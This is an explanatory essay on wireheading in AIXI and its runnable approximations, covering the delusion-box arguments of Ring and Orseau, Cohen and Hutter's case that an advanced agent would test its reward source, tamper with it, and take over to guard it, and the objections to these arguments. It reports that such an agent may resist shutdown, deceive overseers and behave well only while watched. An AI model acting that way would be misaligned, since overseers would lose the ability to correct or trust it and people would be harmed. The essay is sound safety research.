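# Wireheading in Computable Approximations of AIXI

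## AIXI, reward signals and wireheading

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 to study how a perfectly rational agent would behave in a world it knew nothing about if computing power were unlimited. No computer can run AIXI, but theorists can still prove things about it. Some have argued that such an agent would take control of its own reward instead of doing the task its designers had in mind, a failure they call wireheading.

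There is very little direct evidence on whether computable approximations of AIXI seize control of their rewards. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, presented software that runs simplified variants of AIXI in a web browser. One of its small grid worlds contains a blue tile that replaces the agent's rewards once the agent steps on it. Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, added three more such tiles to the software. As far as they knew, the original browser demonstration was the only earlier experimental test of the theory of wireheading.

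### The loop of action, observation and reward

At each step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment then returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the action might be a limb movement and the observation a camera image. Rewards can be sparse, as when a chess-playing agent gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other step. The history $h_{<t}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$, $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$.

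A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given the history. An environment is a rule $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ that assigns a probability to each possible percept, given the history and the latest action. Many standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the current state of the world contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the agent can always recover from a mistake. The theory of AIXI makes neither assumption. Percepts may depend on something the agent did a thousand steps ago, and the environment may contain traps the agent can't escape. The theory therefore allows an environment to include a device that permanently changes the agent's rewards.

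The agent should care about more than its next reward, since a greedy choice now can cost a lot later. But a plain sum of rewards over an endless future is usually infinite. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies each future reward by a factor $\gamma_k$ that shrinks quickly enough for the sum to stay finite. With the common geometric discount at a rate of 0.99 per step, a reward 69 steps away counts for half as much as the same reward now. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is then the discounted sum of rewards that the agent can expect from following it:

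$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\middle|\, h_{<t}\right]$$

The optimal policy for an environment $\nu$ is the one with the highest value in $\nu$. Finding it requires knowing $\nu$, so Hutter proposed AIXI as an agent for environments that are not known in advance.

### The AIXI formula

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version of AIXI in one line. It leaves out discounting and gives the agent a fixed lifetime that ends at cycle $m$. With $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ standing for all the actions and all the percepts of that lifetime, the agent's action in cycle $k$ is

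$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\left[\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\right]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The line is easiest to read from right to left. The letter $q$ stands for a program, and $U$ for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so it is a complete hypothesis about how the world responds. The last sum covers every program whose output matches the history so far and one imagined continuation of it, and weights each program by $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit program gets about a millionth. AIXI therefore keeps every hypothesis that fits the evidence but gives much more weight to the simple ones. It learns by dropping a program from the sum once the program's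 output differs from what the agent has actually seen. Noisy environments need no special treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. Maximization and summation alternate to its left, once for each remaining cycle. Each "max" picks the best action available at that point, and each sum averages over the percepts that might follow. Computer scientists call this an expectimax search. It works like the minimax search of a chess program, but with chance outcomes in place of the opponent's moves.

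Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter has four times the weight of the longer, so their probabilities are 80 and 20 percent. One action earns a reward of 1 if the shorter program is right, another earns 10 if the longer program is right, and each earns nothing otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.8 and 2, so AIXI takes the second action, even though it probably earns nothing. A large enough reward can outweigh considerable doubt, and a device that can set the reward to any number offers very large rewards.

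### AIμ, AIξ and AIXI

AIXI has two close relatives, and the experiments use those rather than AIXI itself. The first is AIμ, which already knows the true environment (theorists call it $\mu$) and only has to plan. It serves mainly as a yardstick for the others. The second, AIξ, starts from a set of candidate environments, its model class $\mathcal{M}$, and averages their predictions:

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

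The weight $w_\nu$ is the agent's degree of belief in candidate $\nu$. After each percept, Bayes' rule multiplies that weight by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so candidates gain weight if they gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture $\xi$ did, and lose weight if they gave it a lower one. AIξ then picks the actions with the highest expected reward under the mixture. AIXI is the version of this agent whose model class contains every computable environment, with starting weights of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length of the shortest program that describes it.

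An agent cannot come to believe in a world outside its model class, whatever it sees, because Bayes' rule can never raise a weight above zero. AIXI's class excludes only worlds that no program can simulate, while the class of a version that runs in a browser excludes almost all worlds. In the basic AIXIjs setup, the candidates differ only in the location of the dispenser, a tile that gives reward with a fixed probability, so a ten-by-ten grid allows at most a hundred candidates.

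Aslanides compared AIμ and AIξ on such a grid over 50 runs, with a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four. As expected, AIμ earned far more, because it knew the environment from the start. AIξ's results varied widely. In some runs it found the dispenser early, and in others it went into the wrong part of the maze and never found it in the time allowed. Although AIμ had nothing to learn, it also fell short of the best possible average, largely because of its planning.

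### What an approximation has to replace

Hutter describes AIXI as "only limit-computable". Roughly, a computer could keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could tell when it had. This is because AIXI sums over programs, some of which run forever without printing their next percept, and no general method can tell those apart from programs that are merely slow. Kolmogorov complexity is incomputable for the same reason.

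Hutter's reduced version of AIXI, AIXI*tl*, restricts the programs and is computable in principle, but it is still far too slow to use. The search over futures is a separate obstacle, because the number of futures multiplies at every step by the number of actions times the number of possible percepts. With four actions and ten percepts, there are about four billion possible futures after only six steps.

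So a programmer has to replace the two parts of the agent that Hutter names as its key elements, learning and planning. For learning, the programmer replaces the sum over all programs with something much smaller. In AIXIjs this is usually a model class written by hand. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best-known approximation, instead uses context tree weighting, a method from data compression, as Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, the website that accompanies the software. For planning, both systems sample a limited number of futures, simulate each for a limited number of steps, and choose the action that looks best.

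Aslanides's planning experiments used a default of 600 simulated futures, each six steps long. At a discount rate of 0.99, the first six steps carry about 6 percent of the total weight of all future rewards, and the planner ignores the rest. The planner also has no built-in assumptions about the environment, such as that a step left followed by a step right leads back to the same place, so it wastes simulations on plans that go back and forth. This is much of the reason AIμ did worse than the optimum even with a perfect model of the grid.

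A computable approximation of AIXI cannot plan to use a reward-replacing device if its model class contains no such device, or if reaching the device takes more steps than its planner simulates. A small program's failure to wirehead is therefore weak evidence about AIXI. A small program that does wirehead is more informative, but how much more depends on how much of the behavior its designer built in through the model class.

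### Wireheading

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward signal, or of the inputs that determine it, instead of doing the task its designers meant to encourage. The word goes back to experiments on rats. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, reported that current delivered to certain parts of a rat's brain acts as a reward. According to the memoir of James Olds in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds was using a hand-held button to give a rat quarter-second bursts of current as it moved around an open enclosure when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the spot where it had received the last burst. The experimenters quickly built an apparatus that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked for it "energetically and persistently" (Pallikaras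 and Shizgal, 2022, *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*).

Retellings in the AI literature usually add that the rats forgot to eat and sleep. *Dopamine and Beyond*, a review of the field, confirms that rats will pursue this kind of stimulation in preference to food and water, but that finding rests on a wider body of later research, not on the 1954 paper alone. The analogy with a scheming machine is also looser than it sounds, because experimenters wired the rat's brain to a switch and put the switch within reach, so the rat did not have to break into anything. The designers of the AIXIjs demonstrations did more or less the same with their tiles.

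*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. AIXI's formula contains only the observed reward, which is why one might expect AIXI to behave like the rat. As long as the two rewards agree, an agent that maximizes one also maximizes the other. But if an action makes them diverge and raises the observed reward, AIXI favors that action, and no term in the formula penalizes it.

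AIXI is a dualistic agent, meaning it stands outside the world it acts on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likens it to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen without supposing that the game is simulating the player. Taken strictly, this dualism rules out wireheading, because the agent's actions never tamper with its own inputs, reward function or beliefs. But AIXI's formula covers all computable environments, including some in which an action changes how the environment computes every later reward. So although AIXI cannot represent an edit to its own code, it can represent a tile or a switch that fixes its reward at the maximum.

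Wireheading is easy to confuse with the exploitation of a badly written reward function, often called specification gaming. In the standard example, which Majha and colleagues cite, an AI in a boat-racing game learned to circle one spot and repeatedly collect a stray reward there, without ever reaching the finish line. The scoring worked as programmed but rewarded the wrong behavior, and a better scoring rule would have fixed it. Everitt and colleagues give a different case. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a hypothetical agent, if capable enough, could use it to set the score directly. A better scoring rule would not prevent this kind of wireheading, because the agent could overwrite the score under any rule.

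People use "wireheading" for several subtly different things, which prompted the forum post *clarifying wireheading terminology*. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as the subset of "reward hacking" that involves tampering with the measurement. Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and specification gaming as separate kinds of failure and conjecture that no other kind of misalignment exists. That conjecture is a much bolder claim, and the experiments on wireheading do not need it. The disagreement is mostly about labels. The 2025 paper also holds that wireheading calls for a different remedy from other reward hacking, namely a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot come to control it. This is consistent with the two game examples.

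In 2012 Hutter, who invented AIXI, guessed that a robot with an AIXI brain would "likely" not hack its reward system, because a robot that did so would die and its long-term reward would be small. He also referred readers to Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who had argued the year before that a reward maximizer would hack its reward system.

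## What theory predicts an ideal reward maximizer would do

Hutter expected a reward-hacking robot to die, but Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) described an agent that fixes its reward at the maximum and then acts as if survival were its only purpose. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" backed by "arguments" and gave proofs only where they could, so the results depend heavily on their assumptions.

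### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau start with an agent very like AIXI and divide its surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box, which every percept passes through on its way to the agent. Each action combines a move in the inner environment with a program for the box to run. At first the program passes percepts through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that sets the reward to 1 at every step regardless of what happens. The box represents any real shortcut of this kind, such as reprogramming the hardware that hands out rewards.

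The argument that a reward-seeking agent would use the box makes several assumptions. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent cares equally about all rewards up to a fixed number of steps ahead (Ring and Orseau say that other computable horizons would also work). The inner environment cannot read the program in the box, so nothing in the world reacts to the cheating. Nothing can damage or alter the agent. Finally, the agent did not know at the start that its actions had two parts, but it has already explored enough to consider the box as likely to exist as the argument requires. The argument depends heavily on this last assumption, which takes the discovery of the box for granted.

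Let $P$ be the probability that the agent gives to the box's existence, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work if the box does exist. Programming the box to report 1 then brings an expected reward of at least $P$ per step. Leaving the box alone brings at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$, on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward of 1. So the agent uses the box, at the latest, when

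$$P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields no reward, the agent switches once it thinks the box is more than 50 percent likely to exist. If honest work means visiting a dispenser that gives a reward of 1 three times in four, the threshold is 80 percent. If honest work already yields the maximum reward, no probability is high enough, because the box cannot increase the agent's reward.

The inequality depends on what the agent believes, not on whether it has ever used the box, so an agent could seek out a device whose existence it had only inferred. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that people can see how such a shortcut would raise reward, and that there is "no principled reason" why an advanced reward-maximizing system could not do the same.

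### Three other agents

Ring and Orseau made parallel arguments about three agents that differ from the reward-seeker only in what they value and how they weigh the future.

The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It uses the box if faking the right observations saves enough time. If faking takes five steps and the real work takes eight, a one-in-eight chance that the box exists is enough. The prediction-seeking agent gets 1 each time it correctly predicts its next input. Once it assigns a high probability to a box existing, it has the box produce a predictable sequence, because it would keep making prediction errors in the real world.

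Unlike the other agents, the knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box consistently. It tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can by some distant step. The box doesn't help because the agent writes the box's output and would see the same output in every world that has a box. The agent needs observations from the inner environment to distinguish those worlds. Ring and Orseau argue this for a version of the agent that already knows its environment, and expect the learning version to behave similarly. They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. However, the agent behaves as intended only because learning was all its designers wanted from it.

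The reward-seeking agent also has an advantage over the goal-seeker and the predictor, because it needs to fake only its reward. The other two have to replace their observations, which blinds them to the world. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeker to a drug user who can still reason and see what is going on around it. This leaves it well placed to notice threats.

### An agent with something to lose

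Ring and Orseau point out that the agents in the argument so far are immortal and therefore have nothing to lose by using the box. They then drop this assumption by placing the agent's program inside the inner environment, where both the agent and the environment can rewrite it. An infinitely fast computer outside the world runs whatever program is there. Standard AIXI is a dualistic agent with no such program in its environment, so this result concerns a modified agent.

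For comparison, Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its program is still the original one, and 0 otherwise. They then consider a reward-seeking agent under three special conditions:

- Its program can change in only one way, into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always makes the box output 0.
- Information about the inner environment, including the true reward, still reaches it.
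- It already knows its environment and has nothing to learn.

This agent keeps the box at 1 and collects the maximum reward of 1 as long as its original program is intact, and it collects nothing otherwise. The best policy for the reward-seeker is therefore also the best policy for the survival agent.

The result depends heavily on how the simpleton, the replacement program, behaves. If it left the box at 1, the rewards would continue after the change, so the agent would have no reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau still think the special case has a wider meaning, and they expect a learning agent to behave the same way in the limit. More generally, an agent that already receives the maximum reward can probably only lose by a change.

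Trying to protect its program can also stop an agent from exploring. Suppose the environment deletes the program for one step whenever the agent takes a particular action. Once a survival agent considers this likely enough, it never takes the action again, even if the danger has passed. A very cautious agent might therefore never discover a device that would have served it well. Ring and Orseau adapted this argument from one Orseau had made about AIXI.

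### Why an agent would test what its reward depends on

Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has found the box. In their 2022 paper *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne give a reason why an advanced agent would look for it.

By then Hutter had already argued the opposite of the 2012 guess. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter applied the argument to AIXI by name. AIXI's model class includes the hypothesis that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If the designers deliver reward this way, the hypothesis is true and will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. They wrote that if some policy would then let AIXI take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, AIXI "would find that policy and execute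 it".

The 2022 paper uses a thought experiment, which Cohen and Hutter summarized in an article that The Decoder republished. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is there to remove the usual difficulty of putting human values into a formula.

Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Either its reward equals the number on the box, or it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. An earlier paper, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), describes a similar pair, the reward a human operator gives and the reward the computer has stored. Arbital's *Environmental goals* illustrates the underlying problem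 with an AI whose designers reward it for putting an apricot on a plate. The agent's percept of the apricot is not the apricot itself, and a capable agent could produce that percept in other ways.

The agent can test which hypothesis is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the hypothesis that the reward depends on the number on the box. From then on, the agent tries to maximize the number the camera sees.

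In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the full argument, which runs from this test to a takeover:

1. The agent can think of hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person can.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out with an overwhelming bias toward the hypothesis that its designers intended.
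4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap compared with what the agent stands to gain.
5. The agent has enough possible actions that some course of action would let it take control of its reward for good.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat less capable ones, including humans, in any contest that it is possible to win.

AIXI meets assumptions 1 and 2 more or less by definition, since its model class includes every computable hypothesis and its planning accounts for the benefit of anything it might learn. Whether it meets assumption 3 depends on the environment. AIXI strongly favors simple hypotheses, so a version that plays only chess might never give the proximal model much weight, because "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than "I get reward when a computer on a planet called Earth records a win for me". The difference in simplicity is much smaller for an agent that already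 needs a detailed model of computers and cameras to do its job.

The interviewers asked whether designers could settle the matter in advance by covering the camera a few times during training and marking those rewards as wrong. Cohen replied that the proximal model would still fit with a small amendment, that the reward is what the camera sees except when someone has marked it as wrong. This makes the hypothesis somewhat longer and so less probable. Cohen thinks it is worth studying whether designers could lengthen it enough this way to keep the agent from considering it.

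Whether Assumption 4 holds depends mostly on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose a test sacrifices one unit of reward, and control of the reward would raise the agent's average from 0.5 to 1 per step. With 1,000 steps to go, control would add 500 units, so the test is worthwhile if the proximal model has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being right. With six steps to go, control would add only 3 units, and the chance must exceed one in three. Cohen agrees that short-sighted agents are an exception, because an experiment takes up a larger share of the time they care about.

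### From control to takeover

After the test, the agent's goal is for the camera to record a 1 forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or meddling humans. In Cohen's example, an agent can cut the risk of losing its maximum reward over the next million years from one in a million to one in ten million. It would do so because its objective has no term for the energy it spends. Cohen and Hutter conclude that people would compete with the agent for all the usable energy on Earth and would lose.

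One of the interviewers objected that the agent could more easily hack its own memory and leave the world alone. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch it off, so the hack would bring little reward in the long run unless the agent also stopped them. For the same reason, he doubts that an agent too weak to take over would tamper visibly at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) similarly argues that an agent that expects to tamper with its reward later has reason to preserve itself and deceive people now, and may pursue its assigned rewards only to avoid suspicion. The theory can therefore predict good behavior for a long time where people are watching, but an agent in a grid world without people has no reason to delay tampering.

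### Objections to the argument

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce agents that want reward. On this view, reward strengthens whatever thoughts and habits came before it. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. This strengthens the robot's habits of finding and moving trash. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no established tendency to press it. It even has a reason not to, since pressing the button would make it stop caring about trash. Turner's analysis mainly concerns model-free methods, which adjust an agent's behavior directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

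Turner acknowledges that AIXI is different and says that, unless its reward is something like constant, it "will always kill you and then wirehead forever". Turner doesn't think this matters in practice because AIXI is not, as far as Turner knows, the limit of any real system trained with reinforcement learning. According to the forum post *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagreed and argued that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do optimize reward.

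Cohen replies to Turner that some tasks require an agent to learn its goal as it goes. An agent that faces one new video game after another has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what counts as success, and it could then tamper with that observation. Cohen also doubts that an agent could be far better than any person at maximizing reward without trying to. Turner had pointed to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and responds only to what has happened, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A learning algorithm with a model of the world can also train on situations it simulates.

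This dispute is unresolved for trained neural networks, but it matters less for the approximations of AIXI, which search explicitly for the actions with the highest predicted reward and so fall on AIXI's side of Turner's distinction. For the same reason, a wireheading AIXI approximation would not show that Turner is wrong about other systems.

Philosophers have questioned the takeover part of the argument. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) criticizes general arguments that AI will seek power. Thorstad gives the example that someone can find money useful for many goals and still refuse to rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because of their other values. Thorstad also describes a "wise fool" problem, in which theorists imagine agents clever enough to overpower humanity but unable to recognize or respond to the reasons against doing so.

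AIXI, however, values nothing but reward, so it could predict every human objection perfectly and still give those objections no weight except where they affected its reward. Thorstad's criticism is therefore a much stronger reason to doubt that advanced AI will resemble AIXI than to doubt the predictions about AIXI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), a later paper, notes that many examples of AI systems learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. Agents in small grid worlds are among the simplest such systems.

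### Sitting idle or guarding the device

Predictions about what a wireheaded agent would do depend on whether we assume it can lose its reward. The popular picture assumes it cannot, so the agent sits still forever. Cohen and Hutter assume it can, so their agent builds defenses to protect its reward.

If the device gives the maximum reward forever, whatever the agent does next, all of the agent's actions have the same value. The theory then predicts indifference, not idleness, and the agent's behavior depends on how its programmer breaks ties. Ring and Orseau's agent takes the tied action that comes first alphabetically. Another agent might act at random or carry on with its old task.

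If there is a small chance that the reward will stop for good, the agent has a reason to protect it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a permanent reward of 1 per step has a total value of 100. A 1 percent risk of losing it at each step cuts that to about 50, so an agent that could remove the risk would give up a lot of reward to do so. Usually it wouldn't have to give up any, because the device keeps delivering reward while the agent works to protect it. An ideal agent would act to remove even a risk of one in a million per step, which lowers the total value by only 0.01.

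An approximate agent probably would not guard against such an unlikely loss. The default AIXIjs planner simulates only 3,600 steps in total, so it would almost never encounter an event with a one-in-a-million chance per step. An agent therefore guards against a loss only if its model includes that loss, the loss could happen within the planning horizon, and some available action makes it less likely. Otherwise, the agent is again indifferent.

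Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter used this in BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a theoretical agent designed to have no incentive to seek power over the outside world. BoMAI shares a sealed room with a human operator and maximizes only the rewards in the current episode, which ends when the operator leaves. By the time it can affect anything outside, it has already received all of those rewards. Cohen concedes in the interview that such an agent might still manipulate the operator into giving it undeserved rewards. So an agent can wirehead without any incentive to take over the world.

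It is less certain that an agent guarding its reward would also gather resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for almost any goal, but warns that the claim may predict little, since an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring. It is more predictive for agents close to absolute power, and an agent in a small maze is far from that. Some agents might seek power whether or not they had a reward to protect. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) studies Self-AIXI, a relative of AIXI, and reinterprets one term in its formula as an exploration bonus that draws the agent toward states where it has more influence.

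### Six separate predictions

It is possible for an agent to confirm some of these predictions and not others, since each depends on somewhat different assumptions:

1. The agent prefers the device. When it can choose between the device and honest work, it chooses the device, as long as it is confident enough that the device exists and pays more.
2. It plans to use the device before ever trying it. It heads for the device because its model predicts a high reward there. An agent that only repeats what has paid off before would first have to stumble on the device by accident.
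3. It abandons the task. This follows if the task takes time away from the device or adds nothing to the reward, though in the second case the agent is merely indifferent and might keep working.
4. It experiments to learn what the reward depends on. Its model class has to contain at least two hypotheses that fit the past equally well, and a test has to be cheap compared with the benefit.
5. It guards the device. It has to foresee a loss of reward within its planning horizon and have some way of making that loss less likely.
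6. It gathers resources to guard the device. Its world has to contain resources that would lower the risk further, and the agent has to be able to get them.

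## How MC-AIXI-CTW learns and plans, and what it was tested on

Testing any of these predictions requires an agent that runs on a real computer. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) introduced the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI. The agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, learns with context tree weighting (CTW), a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence, and plans with ρUCT, which simulates many possible futures. It learned several small games and a version of Pac-Man from experience alone. None of its nine test domains gave it a way to alter its reward signal, so the experiments provide no evidence for or against wireheading. But the agent's design is published in full, so we can work out what it could learn about a reward device.

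### Predicting the next bit

The agent stores its history as a string of zeros and ones. In a small grid world, for example, each action takes two bits, and each observation and each reward takes one. The agent predicts each percept one bit at a time.

The simplest way to predict a bit is to count what came before. If the agent has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky-Trofimov (KT) estimate of the probability that the next bit is a one is

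$$P(1) = \frac{b + \tfrac{1}{2}}{a + b + 1}$$

This gives one half when there are no data and approaches the observed frequency as data accumulate. It never reaches 0 or 1, so the agent never treats any percept as impossible.

Counting zeros and ones alone misses patterns. Half the bits in the string 01010101 are ones, but the next bit is very likely a zero. An agent can learn this pattern by keeping separate counts for each context, meaning the last few bits before the one it is predicting. Longer contexts can capture more complicated patterns, but the agent sees each one less often and so has less data about it. The best length differs from one situation to another.

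CTW avoids having to choose a length. It keeps a tree of counts for every context up to a maximum depth $D$. The root counts all the bits. Below it, one node counts the bits that followed a zero and another counts the bits that followed a one, and each further level adds one more bit of context. Every node $n$ above the maximum depth then mixes two explanations of the bits it has seen:

$$P_w^{n} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{\mathrm{KT}}^{n} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_w^{n0}\,P_w^{n1}$$

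Here $P_{\mathrm{KT}}^{n}$ is the probability that the KT estimates give to all the node's bits if further context makes no difference. The product $P_w^{n0}P_w^{n1}$ is the probability of the same bits if the next bit of context does matter and the two nodes below need separate counts. Nodes at the maximum depth use the KT estimate alone. To find the probability of a bit, the agent divides the value the root would have if that bit came next by the root's current value.

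For the alternating string, a tree that looks back only one bit mixes two explanations, one that uses the previous bit and one that ignores it. Each starts with a weight of one half. After a starting bit and eight more, the data are 70 times as probable under the first explanation as under the second, so the first now has about 99 percent of the weight. The latest bit is a 1, and all four earlier 1s were followed by 0s, so the first explanation gives another 1 only a 10 percent chance. The second still gives it 50 percent, and the mixture gives about 11 percent.

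Half the weight at each node goes to stopping there, so complex trees start with less weight than simple ones, much as long programs start with less weight than short ones in AIXI. A mixture of all trees of depth five or less contains 458,330 trees, and Veness and colleagues used depths between 32 and 96, which give far more. The agent updates only the nodes along one path for each new bit, so the work grows in proportion to the depth rather than the number of trees.

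### One tree for each bit of the percept

A single tree for all the percept bits would mix counts for observation bits with counts for reward bits, so Veness and colleagues gave each bit its own tree. The tree for the $i$-th bit uses the last $D+i-1$ bits as context, including the earlier bits of the same percept. The probability of the whole percept is the product of its bits' probabilities. The contexts also include actions, but the agent does not predict these, because it chooses them.

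The depth of the trees limits how far back the agent can look. A depth of 96 bits covers 24 steps in the grid world, where each step takes four bits, but fewer than four steps in Pac-Man, where each step takes 26. If the Pac-Man agent had used a reward device five steps earlier, that action would no longer be in the context. The agent could still predict high rewards if the device had left a recent trace, such as a run of unusually high rewards.

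Veness and colleagues acknowledge the restricted model class as one of two main limitations. The agent does badly in any world that a tree of limited depth predicts badly, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Planning with ρUCT

The agent's second part, ρUCT, replaces AIXI's exhaustive search over futures. It generalizes UCT, a search method used in programs that play the board game Go. ρUCT simulates a limited number of futures (the sample budget $\kappa$), each extending $m$ steps ahead (the planning horizon). Each simulation starts from the agent's actual history and samples percepts from the context trees' predictions.

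The planner gradually builds a second kind of tree, made of imagined histories. As long as a simulation stays in the part it has already built, the planner picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

In this formula, $h$ is the history so far, real and imagined, and $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward of earlier simulations that took action $a$ at that point. The lowest and highest possible rewards are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$ puts every domain on the same scale. $T(h)$ counts the simulations that have passed through $h$, and $T(ha)$ counts those that went on to take action $a$. The square root is an exploration term that is large for actions the planner has rarely simulated, and the constant $C$ sets its weight. The planner tries any action it has not yet simulated before it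 applies the formula.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, the horizon is 10 and $C$ is 1. Out of 100 simulations, 80 took action A and averaged a total reward of 5, while 20 took action B and averaged 3. With natural logarithms, A scores 0.50 + 0.24 = 0.74 and B scores 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78. The planner simulates B next, in case the first 20 attempts were unlucky.

When a simulation reaches a history the planner hasn't simulated before, it finishes with a playout, a series of random actions up to the horizon. The planner adds up the simulation's rewards and includes the total in the average of every node the simulation visited. Once the budget runs out, the agent takes the next action with the highest average.

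Because the planner averages the results of its simulations, it initially undervalues a reward that only a precise series of moves can reach. With four possible actions, a random playout has a 1 in 64 chance of following a particular three-step route, so a reward at the end of that route barely raises the average at first. If a simulation does reach the reward, the selection formula sends more simulations the same way, and the average climbs toward the route's true value.

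The agent keeps updating its context trees during each simulation, as if the simulated percepts were real, and undoes those updates afterward. Planning can therefore, in principle, account for the benefit of an experiment.

In practice the horizon is too short for this to produce enough exploration. Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent choose random actions, with a probability that started at 90 percent or more in every domain and decreased over time. An agent that explores this way would probably step on a nearby reward device by accident long before it planned to.

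### What the theory guarantees in the limit

For a given model of the world, ρUCT's value estimates converge to the true values over the horizon as the number of simulations grows, and the probability of choosing an inferior action goes to zero. This guarantee covers only planning. If the model is poor, ρUCT still converges to the best plan under that model, which may not be the best plan in the actual environment.

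The learning guarantee applies to environments where the probabilities of what happens next depend only on a limited number of recent steps, by a rule that never changes. If the trees are deep enough to cover those steps, the total expected squared prediction error over $n$ steps grows no faster than the logarithm of $n$, so the average per step shrinks toward zero.

Veness and colleagues combine the two results to argue that the agent's average reward can come arbitrarily close to the optimum, given a long enough life and horizon, though they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. It also requires an environment in which no mistake is permanent, so that some way of acting makes every possible stretch of recent history recur again and again. The argument therefore does not cover the permanent devices that theorists of wireheading usually have in mind, such as a button that fixes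 the reward forever, because the ordinary rewards never return after the first press. A switch that the agent could turn off again need not violate the condition.

AIXI has no general guarantee of this kind either. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that a bad choice of starting weights can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behavior.

### The nine test domains

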